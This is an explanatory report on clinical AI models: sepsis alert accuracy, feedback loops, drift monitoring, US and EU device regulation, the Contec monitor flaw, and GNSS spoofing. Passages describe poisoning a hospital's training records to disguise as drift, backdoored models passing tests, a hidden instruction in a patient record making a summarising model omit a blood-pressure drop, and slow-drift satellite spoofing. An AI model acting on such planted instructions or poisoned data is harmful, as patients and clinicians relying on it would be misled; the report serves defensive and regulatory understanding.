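Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had tuned it to their own patients. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model did not flag.

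| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

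A hospital can't simply copy another's settings. Michigan missed 40% of sepsis cases at an alert threshold of 14, and it would have missed more at Emory's threshold of 37.

The 60% figure is also generous. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the share caught there from 60% to 42%.

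Other evaluations found similar AUROCs. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi in one emergency department, where the new version scored 0.90 and the old one 0.77. Dutta's team also ran the new version on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system without showing staff the scores. Its AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, and 0.85 under one used for public health surveillance. At thresholds chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, 11.4%, 6.8% and 5.9% of flagged patients had sepsis under those definitions, respectively. A hospital that changed its definition of sepsis could therefore see a large change in measured accuracy even if the model and the patients stayed the same.

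The result also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two methods on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. When they counted patients, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they instead checked at regular intervals whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were correct.

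Counting by patient makes the model look better than it is because it ignores early false alarms about patients who develop sepsis later. Nurses still have to answer those alarms. Muting can add to the problem, because an early false alarm then silences the correct one that would have followed. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance.

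These hospitals used the model without local tuning, which probably explains part of the poor result. At the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next 12 hours was between 0.75 and 0.85. But staff would still have faced 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within that time.

### When sepsis becomes rarer

Alerts can become less reliable even if the model keeps the same sensitivity and specificity. If p is the share of patients who develop sepsis, the share of alerts that are right is

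(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

Tuttle and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6% per patient. The table applies these figures to 10,000 hospitalisations, and its middle row uses the sepsis rate of the Boston hospitals.

| Sepsis rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 434 | 1,153 | 27% |
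| 3.3% | 205 | 1,199 | 15% |
| 1% | 62 | 1,228 | 5% |

When the sepsis rate falls from 3.3% to 1%, the number of correct alerts drops by 70%, but the total number of alerts drops by only 8%. Staff are almost as busy as before, and someone who monitors only the total would hardly notice a change.

This could happen if a hospital got better at preventing infections or started running the model on a wider group of patients. At Mass General Brigham, 10% of patients admitted through the emergency department had sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, compared with 0.3% of those sent home.

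Specificity usually changes with the patient population, because healthier patients are easier to tell from septic ones. MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half of Michigan's, but a larger share of its alerts were correct because its specificity was 96%, compared with 83% at Michigan. At 83% specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct.

### When staff act on the prediction

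A prediction model can also look inaccurate because its warnings help staff prevent what it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. The warning then looks like a false alarm in the records.

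Suppose the model predicts a 40% risk for each of 100 patients, and 40 of them would fall ill without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent half of the cases, so only 20 fall ill. An analyst who compares predictions with outcomes will conclude that the model predicts twice the true risk. If the hospital then retrains the model on these records, it will predict a 20% risk for similar patients. With an alert threshold of 30%, staff would no longer receive a warning, and if they stopped giving the treatment, 40 in 100 such patients would fall ill.

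The feedback can also make a wrong prediction come true. In another of their hypothetical cases, a hospital has a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body and offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they do not get the machine, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance. The hospital will never find out whether the machine has improved enough to save such patients.

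*Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes a simulation with 130,000 intensive care admissions in which acting on a model's predictions gradually made them less accurate. Retraining did not solve the problem. After one retraining, a model that predicted deaths raised more false alarms than before while catching the same share of deaths.

Sepsis alerts can create a feedback loop because the usual definition of sepsis depends on what doctors order. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient who doesn't need them. If that patient also has signs of organ failure for another reason, the case will count as sepsis and the false alert will look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, but their hospitals had already been using alerts from the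 old one. The silent tests around Boston, where the scores could not affect care, gave AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.89, within the range at the other four systems. The inflation is therefore probably not large, although the hospitals differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

A cleaner test would randomly assign hospitals or wards to use the model or not, and compare patient outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials but note that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Developers could also build a model that predicts the outcome under a stated treatment, which requires good data on which patients received which treatments and why. At a minimum, a hospital can record whether staff acted on each alert, so that analysts do not mistake a prevented case for a false alarm.

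There is little evidence on whether the Epic alerts help patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests a benefit. It found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after the alerts began, but it identified sepsis by billing codes. Staff who look harder for sepsis will also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if the alerts save no lives.

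### Monitoring inputs and outputs

A hospital can monitor the data going into a model, the scores coming out, or how well those scores match what later happened to the patients. Checks on inputs and outputs do not require a confirmed diagnosis, so they can start immediately. They typically compare a recent batch of data with an older reference batch and raise an alarm if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

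Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested this on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. An AI model checked the X-rays for 14 kinds of abnormality. A monitor that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the start and end of the first wave, both with a delay. The model's average AUROC hardly moved, so a hospital tracking only that average would have missed the change. An average over 14 findings can also hide a decline in one of them, and the researchers found scores for single findings more sensitive.

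The delay depends mostly on how many images the hospital takes. When researchers raised the proportion of male patients in one experiment, the monitor never detected the change with batches of 500 images. With batches of 4,000, it detected the change once the increase reached 40%. A large radiology provider may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months. The type of change matters too. The monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but detected an increase in those over 65 only when it reached 30%, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

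A monitor can raise an alarm even when the model is no less accurate. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal values of two chest X-ray models in a way that mathematically could not affect their answers. A monitor that watched these internal values raised an alarm in all six trials, while one that watched the outputs raised none. The researchers also changed the images, for example by blurring or brightening them. The monitor of internal values raised an alarm for 97% of these changes and the output monitor for 52%. The average shift in the output probabilities was the best indicator of how much the models' probability errors grew. Neither model had met the researchers' own minimum for accuracy, so these percentages may not apply to good commercial products.

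In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring system with two commercial chest X-ray products at two NHS trusts, using past scans to simulate live use. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells the system. The system keeps a running total of the evidence that a product has begun to report a finding too often or too rarely, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. Small deviations can therefore add up, but the researchers set the system to look for a doubling or halving of the odds of a finding, so it could be slow to detect smaller changes. The products' outputs were mostly stable. Most of the unusual inputs came from poor image quality, which staff can correct.

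These results cover only one trust. The system deleted its raw data after 30 days, so the other trust's data were gone by the time the researchers tried to collect them. A hospital that wants to investigate slow drift or a suspected attack needs to keep its records for much longer.

Luis and colleagues also monitored the readers, radiology staff who accepted or rejected the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one trust and rose at the other, which may mean that readers there had begun to accept its findings too readily. If so, any accuracy check that treats the readers' judgments as correct will make the AI look more accurate as the readers become less careful.

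### Waiting for outcomes

Checking predictions against outcomes is the most direct test of accuracy, but the outcomes may not be known for days or months, and a hospital needs enough of them to detect a change. If the share of flagged patients who have sepsis falls from 14.5% to 10%, the hospital needs about 440 flagged patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with an ordinary statistical test. The three hospitals around Boston would have flagged that many in about eight days, while a small hospital that flags five patients a day would need three months.

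Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk, can fail while the AUROC stays high. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* examines a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on the next six years. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, but its average error in the number of beds needed per day grew from 0.04 to 7.42. The model still ranked patients well, but bed managers need an accurate total. The 0.04 comes from the training data, which exaggerates the increase.

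Performance was worst between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months raised the average AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, which covered 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, researchers updated a model only when a monitor detected drift, and this also improved the model's performance during the pandemic. The monitor did not require data on patients' outcomes, and it detected changes in where patients came from and in important laboratory tests.

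Without a shock like COVID-19, the decline can be slow. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 1.83 million records in which four models gradually got worse over two and a half years, most noticeably after one year. Dutta and colleagues detected no drift in the Epic model, but they followed it for less than six months.

### Poisoned records that look like drift

Retraining on recent records also lets an attacker influence the model through data poisoning. Suppose an intruder can edit a hospital's records and slightly lowers the lactate values of patients who went on to develop sepsis. Blood lactate often rises in sepsis, so the retrained model would link dangerous values to a lower risk. The false values could look like the effect of a new laboratory analyser.

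A monitor that compares each month with the previous one may miss such a change. An intruder who lowers the values by a further 1% each month would lower them by about 11% in a year. Detecting the change could make things worse, because a hospital that retrains its model whenever it detects drift would train it on the poisoned records.

To tell poisoning from drift, the hospital needs evidence from outside the records it used for training. It can compare the lactate values with the results stored in the analyser, and check whether the laboratory changed its equipment. It can also compare new data with both last month's data and a fixed reference set, and test every retrained model on a protected set of old cases before using it. A retrained model that starts missing old sepsis cases is suspect, although a model retrained on untampered data can also do worse on old cases if medical practice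 has changed since then.

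## What US and European regulators require of AI medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it, and the FDA can refuse if the device is too easy to tamper with. In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies check most higher-risk devices. Regulators' guidance isn't legally binding in either place, but a maker who ignores it needs another way to show that the device is safe.

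Suppose a company wants to sell a bedside monitor that measures heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen and sends the readings over Wi-Fi to a screen at the nurses' station. Its AI component uses the same readings to detect when a patient is becoming unstable and raises an alarm.

### What US law demands

The company would probably use the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. According to FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI device can be equivalent to one without AI if it has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The company could therefore compare its monitor with one whose alarms follow fixed thresholds.

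Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, has been binding on new submissions since 29 March 2023. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA reads this broadly and includes devices with Bluetooth or just a USB port, even if the maker never meant them to go online.

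The company has three main duties:

- It must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the monitor goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them.
- It must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the monitor and related systems are secure. It has to issue patches for known unacceptable flaws on a regular cycle, and for critical flaws as soon as possible.
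- It must provide a software bill of materials, which lists the monitor's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

Section 524B does not mention AI, though the FDA can add requirements by regulation. A model trained on poisoned data can run on fully patched software, and the bill of materials that the section requires covers software components but not training data.

The section also applies only once a maker submits a device for authorisation. A monitor cleared before March 2023 is not covered until its maker needs a new submission, for example for a major change. Congress did not change the FDA's general powers over the safety of older devices.

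A device maker that neglects the required security processes or patches commits a prohibited act under federal law. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) warns of a further risk under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain government money dishonestly. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle such allegations, without a finding of liability.

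### What the FDA recommends on cybersecurity

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how a maker can satisfy section 524B. The guidance is final but not binding, and it uses "should" to mark a recommendation. The FDA issued the current version on 3 February 2026. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as a minor revision to match a new quality management rule that took effect the day before. That rule is binding and requires makers to manage risks and validate their software.

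The guidance recommends that makers treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an attacker can alter, drop or replay messages. For the imagined monitor, the nurses' screen should check that each reading came from the right monitor and that nobody changed it or resent an old one. The FDA considers this especially important where false data could harm a patient, and gives the link between a glucose sensor and an insulin pump as an example. Many devices attach a simple code to each message to detect accidental errors. The guidance warns against relying on such codes for security, because an attacker who alters a reading can calculate a new code to match.

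Several other recommendations limit the damage from a successful attack. Someone who breaks into one monitor should not find keys that give access to all the others. The monitor should also log security events in a form that investigators can use, which would help them tell an attack from a fault.

Makers usually assess safety risks by estimating how often a part will fail. The FDA argues that this does not work for attacks, because makers cannot tell from past incidents how likely the next one is. It recommends instead judging how easily someone could exploit a flaw. If a hired tester exploits one, the maker should expect attackers to find it easier over the device's life.

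Failing to follow a recommendation can still keep a device off the market. The guidance gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to resist a newly discovered threat. The FDA may ask for more data, and if the data are inadequate, it would probably find that the software is not equivalent to the older product. The maker could not then sell it through the 510(k) route.

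The guidance has a weakness in how it treats AI updates. It distinguishes changes that may affect cybersecurity, such as a new kind of connection, from changes that are unlikely to, such as a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. Retraining the monitor's AI component could fall into the second group, even though poisoned training data would reach patients through a retrained model. If the change needed a new submission, the company could then mostly refer to its earlier security plan and report any critical flaws, instead of submitting full security documents. The FDA says it will still consider known security concerns, whatever the type of change.

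### What the draft on AI devices adds

The January 2025 draft, which is marked "Not for Implementation", covers attacks on the model itself. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the second-priority list. It was still not final in October 2026, when Taylor reported that the FDA had moved its completion to the top-priority list for the following 12 months.

The FDA's reviewers nevertheless seem to be asking about the same subjects. HLC's *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a dramatic increase in questions about AI security, including data poisoning, since the draft and a related industry report appeared. Some concerned products with no internet connection and only a USB port. This is one firm's experience, but it suggests that a maker would be unwise to wait for the final version.

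To counter data poisoning, the FDA suggests that makers authenticate and clean their training data, look for anomalies, and use cryptographic hashes, the short codes that digital signatures also rely on. Like a signature on a scan, a hash would reveal whether someone had later edited the monitor's training records, but not whether the readings were already false when the hospital recorded them.

The draft uses the term "model evasion" for attacks with adversarial examples. It suggests training the model on such examples and strictly checking that inputs fit expected patterns. Under the draft, makers should explain how they handle any resulting loss of accuracy. An input check would block an impossible heart rate of 900, but not a false rate of 70 for a patient whose heart is racing.

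The draft also describes drift that an attacker can cause by shifting the input data slightly over time. It suggests continuous monitoring of the model's performance as one control for forged data.

The company should report at least fuzz testing, in which engineers feed the software malformed inputs to see whether it fails, and penetration testing, in which they try to break in. Both are worth doing, but neither necessarily measures how small a change in the readings would silence the alarm, so a company could do both and learn little about adversarial examples. The draft separately asks makers to test, where the risk justifies it, how well the model performs under foreseeable changes in its inputs.

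For ordinary drift, the draft recommends a plan to monitor changes in patients, disease rates, input data and user behaviour. According to the draft, testing before sale may not fully control the risk, and users may not notice a decline in performance, particularly if the device is highly automated or predicts something that a different clinician will later confirm.

Even so, the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for a device on the 510(k) route unless the rules for that type of device do. It can more readily require one for new types of device and for the highest-risk devices, which go through a fuller review. The imagined monitor would probably reach patients without the company having to check regularly whether its alarms were still accurate. The company would still have to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a slow decline in accuracy may never produce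 an event that anyone recognises as reportable.

### Updates agreed in advance

Retraining can correct drift, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a maker can make changes that the FDA has authorised in advance without a new submission. Congress created the legal basis for these plans in the same 2022 act that added section 524B. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current, final guidance for AI devices. The guidance is not binding, but a maker must keep to its authorised plan to skip the new submission.

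A plan has three parts, which describe the intended changes, set out how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The company might propose to retrain its AI component every six months on data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms. The inputs, the patients and the purpose of the alarm would stay the same. The company would test each new version on a protected set of cases and release it only if it still detected at least 85% of unstable patients and raised no more false alarms than before.

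Suppose the first retrained version detects 87% and cuts false alarms from three per patient per day to two. This version fits the plan, so the company can release it without asking the FDA again. If it detected only 82%, the company could not release it under the plan.

Suppose the engineers discover that the model can also warn an hour before a patient becomes unstable. The plan would not cover this update, however well it performs, because the monitor would be predicting a future event instead of detecting a present one. The company would need a new submission, as it would if it wanted to use an alarm designed for adults on children.

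The plan depends on the quality of its test. If the protected set contains 200 unstable patients, a measured detection rate of 85% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Reducing that to one point would require about 4,900 such patients. A model with a backdoor could pass even the larger test, because none of the protected cases is likely to contain the attacker's pattern. The company would therefore have to secure the new training data as well as test the retrained model.

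### The same monitor in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is binding and has applied since May 2021. A vital-signs monitor whose failure could put a patient in immediate danger falls into class IIb, the second highest of four, so a notified body has to assess it. Makers must develop software according to the state of the art, including for information security, and tell hospitals what protection against unauthorised access they need to provide. Makers must also collect and review data on a device's performance throughout its life. A group of EU regulators published more detailed, non-binding cybersecurity guidance in 2019.

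Article 15 of the EU AI Act names data poisoning and adversarial examples, which the EU Medical Device Regulation does not. The article applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. These systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life, and the maker must state their accuracy in the instructions. Where appropriate, the maker must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model.

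Article 15 also covers feedback loops. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the maker must reduce the risk that biased outputs become its future training data. A sepsis model that learns from cases shaped by its own alerts would pose this risk.

These duties are broader than anything in section 524B, but Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on how easily an attacker may mislead a model. Technical standards are meant to supply the details, but they have taken longer than planned. Until they are ready, a maker and a notified body could reasonably disagree about what "appropriate" means for the imagined monitor. A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

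In June 2025 EU regulators published non-binding guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the two laws apply together. It treats them as complementary, so the monitor would have to satisfy both. The company could keep one set of technical documents and one quality management system, and a single notified body could assess the device under both laws.

The AI Act also has an equivalent of the PCCP. If the maker of a system that continues to learn specifies and documents a change at the first assessment, the change does not require a new assessment under the act. The better-tested alarm would qualify if the company had described the retraining in advance, but the new one-hour prediction would not. The exemption covers only the AI Act, so the notified body may still have to approve a substantial change under the Medical Device Regulation.

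None of the AI Act's high-risk duties yet apply to the monitor. They were due to begin for medical devices on 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Devices already on the market when the duties begin generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, so the company could sell an unchanged monitor for years without meeting Article 15.

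The Commission proposed a larger change in December 2025, as part of a revision of the medical device rules. It would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly, and the EU would instead have to write those duties into the medical device rules. Makers have long complained about two overlapping sets of requirements, but the change could also leave the EU without a binding rule on adversarial examples in medical devices until it wrote a new one.

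| Issue | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Security patches | Binding under section 524B | Binding in general terms under the Medical Device Regulation |
| List of software components | Binding | No explicit requirement in the Medical Device Regulation |
| Poisoned training data and adversarial examples | Recommended in a draft | Binding for AI in medical devices from August 2028 |
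| Monitoring for drift | Recommended in a draft, and generally not required on the 510(k) route | General duty to monitor devices now, specific duty for AI from August 2028 |
| Updates agreed in advance | Available now through a PCCP | Exemption under the AI Act only |

### The Contec CMS8000

Little of the newer US law applies to equipment that hospitals already own, such as the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made bedside monitor. It displays vital signs including heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and is not known to contain an AI component. On 30 January 2025, the FDA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that an outsider could take control of the monitor through the network. The warning also covered the Epsimed MN-120, the same monitor under another name. An attacker could change what the monitor displayed, and CISA warned that staff might then respond wrongly to a patient's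 condition.

CISA had found that the monitor's software tried to contact a fixed internet address that belonged to a university, not to Contec. The monitor could copy files from there and overwrite its own software with them. It also sent patients' details to an outside address. CISA called the function a backdoor and argued that it was not an ordinary update system, because the monitor neither checked the files nor tracked which version it had installed.

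Team82, the research group of the security company Claroty, disagreed in February 2025, concluding that the flaw came from careless design and was not a planted backdoor. It found the same address in Contec's manual, which told hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring station. The monitor would contact that station if the hospital had followed the instructions, but otherwise its request could go out to the internet and reach whoever held the address.

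The manual is good evidence for Team82's view, since somebody hiding a backdoor would have little reason to print its address, but it does not prove what the programmers intended. The risk to patients is much the same either way, because anyone who controlled that address, or could imitate it on the hospital's network, could exploit the flaw. But the explanation affects where investigators should look next, because a careless design may recur in every product built on the same software, including those sold under other brands.

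The FDA told hospitals to unplug the monitors' network cables and switch off their wireless connections. If staff relied on remote monitoring, or could not switch off the wireless connection, they were to stop using the device. There was no patch at the time. Contec had sent CISA a revised version that disabled the network connection, but the suspicious routine switched it on again. Disconnected monitors could stay in use at the bedside, but staff could no longer see the readings at the nurses' station. The FDA said it knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths linked to the flaw.

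Section 524B did not apply when the CMS8000 came on the market, since CISA had published a warning about other flaws in the monitor in 2022, before the section existed. A new monitor with the same function would face a stricter review today. A penetration test might reveal the unexplained connection, and current guidance recommends that makers tell users where the device is meant to send data and where it is meant to receive data from. But the FDA relies largely on documents and tests that the maker supplies, and the authorities learned of the Contec flaw from an outside researcher, not from the original review.

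### What recalls reveal

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common reason. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials.

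The study suggests that the 510(k) route, which often requires no test on patients, clears devices with problems that a trial would have caught. This is plausible, particularly for errors in measurement. But the study compared devices that differed in many other ways, so it cannot show that trials would have prevented the recalls.

The recalls are also a poor measure of how often AI fails. The fault in a recalled device may lie outside its AI component, in a cable, a battery or ordinary software, as with the TruDi recall. A "recall" can also be a software update that doesn't require hospitals to return anything. The share of early recalls is hard to interpret because many of the devices were new. A device authorised in early 2024 could not have had a third-year recall by the time of the study.

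Recalls could undercount faults caused by drift and attacks, because a maker recalls a device only after someone notices a fault. Large companies sell more devices and have more staff to investigate complaints, so they may report more recalls than small companies whose products are no safer.

The FDA has lost people who could investigate such questions. The Reuters investigation that covered TruDi reported in February 2026 that about 15 of the roughly 40 AI scientists in one of the agency's main units for testing medical software had been laid off or had left voluntarily. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which develops policy on AI devices, reportedly lost about a third of its staff. The health department told Reuters that it was trying to increase its capacity. Nobody has shown that the departures led the FDA to clear an unsafe device, but reviewers who each handle more files have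 less time to question a manufacturer's evidence.

### The debate over generative AI devices

The same centre is leading the FDA's work on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other new content. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use such models, with 26 questions on subjects that include risk, testing before sale, monitoring afterwards and AI agents. The discussion paper creates no obligations, and Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

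The paper proposes sorting devices on two scales, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The first is how independently a function acts, from only giving information, to telling the user what to do, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. If the imagined monitor gained a language model that summarised the night's readings for a nurse, it would sit low on the first scale. It would sit at the top of that scale if the model could order a drug by itself.

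How independently an AI function acts is a reasonable guide to its risk, because a person who has to act on an output can also question it. But a nurse who sees only a summary, not the readings behind it, may not notice that a hidden instruction in a patient's record made the model leave out a dangerous drop in blood pressure. The function would count as merely informative, even though in practice the nurse would depend on it entirely.

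The paper also raises the question of how much the FDA needs to know before a device goes on sale. A generative model can answer the same question in different ways, and no test can cover everything a user might type. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks at first and rely more on monitoring after sale. Patients could get useful devices sooner but would bear more of the risk while evidence was being collected. The approach also depends on monitoring that the FDA does not generally require of 510(k) devices today.

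Another set of questions concerns "device master files" for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that a device maker can refer to without seeing it. This could help a small company that builds its device on another company's model and knows little about the training data. It would not by itself ensure that the company learns of a change to the model in time to retest its device.

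Comments were due on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), written on behalf of members that include device makers and developers of foundation models, supported the general approach and the two scales but called for refinements. It warned that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful products, discourage investment and hand leadership in medical AI to other countries. It also asked the FDA to keep the term "device" within its legal definition, which would leave other software outside the framework.

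Organisations of doctors and hospitals were more concerned with who is responsible for mistakes. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that they want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own products. The AMA, the largest association of US doctors, has called for risk-based oversight, which is close to what the Chamber wants. The two sides could agree on how oversight should vary with risk but still disagree about who pays for the monitoring.

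The providers are right that a hospital cannot inspect a model's training data or test the model against every known attack. But the maker may not know that a hospital has replaced its blood pressure cuffs, started admitting sicker patients or connected the monitor to an insecure network. Even if a rule made the maker solely responsible, hospitals would still need to report such changes and share enough patient data for the maker to notice when the alarms go wrong.

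## False satellite positions on ships and aircraft

Ships and aircraft get their positions from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), of which the American GPS is the best known. The satellites are about 20,000 km away, and their signals are so weak on arrival that a transmitter on the ground can overpower them.

Jamming covers the satellite signals with noise, so the receiver can't compute its position. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the receiver computes a false position or time and may give no sign of trouble. Both happen regularly, especially near wars, and neither depends on AI in the equipment. A spoofed receiver calculates correctly from false measurements, much as an insulin-dosing model does with a false glucose reading.

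### From signal delays to a position

Each satellite broadcasts its location and the time of transmission. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get the distance. Light covers about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a receiver whose clock is one microsecond off will get every distance wrong by 300 metres. Satellites carry atomic clocks, but ordinary receivers have cheap ones, so a receiver treats its own clock error as one more unknown. For a satellite at the known position sᵢ, the measured distance is

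ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b,

where x is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. The position has three coordinates, which makes four unknowns in all, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. It starts from a guess and adjusts the four numbers until the equations fit.

Receivers usually pick up more than four satellites, and the extra ones let them check for a faulty satellite, whose distance won't fit the others. Navigators call this check receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). *Jamming and Spoofing of Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS)* (2025), a handbook from the tanker owners' association Intertanko, includes RAIM alongside signal strength in its pocket guide to signal quality. RAIM does little against a spoofer who imitates every satellite at once, because the false distances agree with one another.

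Spoofing at sea can make ships that are kilometres apart appear at the same place on a tracking map. The false signals usually all come from one antenna, so they all take equally long to reach a given ship. The receiver treats this shared delay as a clock error, so it doesn't affect the computed position. Two ships 10 km and 30 km from the transmitter therefore compute the same false position, but their clocks differ by about 67 microseconds.

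### Why a slow drift is hard to catch

A sudden jump of 100 km is easy to notice. A more careful attacker starts with signals that match the true ones and then shifts the false position gradually. At 0.5 metres a second, the error is 30 metres after a minute and 900 metres after half an hour, which is enough to put a ship on a reef.

An autopilot that follows GNSS responds to a false drift by steering the vehicle off course in the opposite direction. Suppose a ship is heading north along a planned line and its false position drifts east at 0.5 metres a second. The autopilot steers slightly west to compensate, so the screen shows the ship on its line while it actually moves steadily west of it. At 15 knots the correction is less than four degrees, about what a one-knot current from the side would require, so the crew has little reason to question the heading.

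Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, which lets a computer track movement from a known starting point without any outside signal. They immediately expose a large jump in the satellite position, but their own small errors add up. A good inertial system on an airliner typically drifts by about one nautical mile an hour, or 0.51 metres a second. A false position that drifts this slowly therefore looks like the inertial system's normal error. Most merchant ships instead have a compass and a log that measures speed through the water, neither of which can distinguish a false drift from a current.

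Radar measures the distance and direction to the coast, so a 900-metre error in the satellite position should show up if a charted headland is in range. In the open ocean there is nothing to compare the position with, but a ship is also less likely to hit something.

The direction of the signals is a better test for a slow drift because it works however small the position error is. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so a receiver with several antennas can detect that false signals all arrive from one point near the horizon. A spoofer could evade this test with several transmitters, but would have to keep them precisely synchronised.

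Many systems merge GNSS with other sensors, often using a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. Suppose an inertial system predicts the position each second, and the filter closes 10% of the gap to the GNSS position. If GNSS drifts by 0.5 metres a second, the gap grows until the correction keeps pace with the drift, which happens at

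0.5 / 0.1 = 5 metres.

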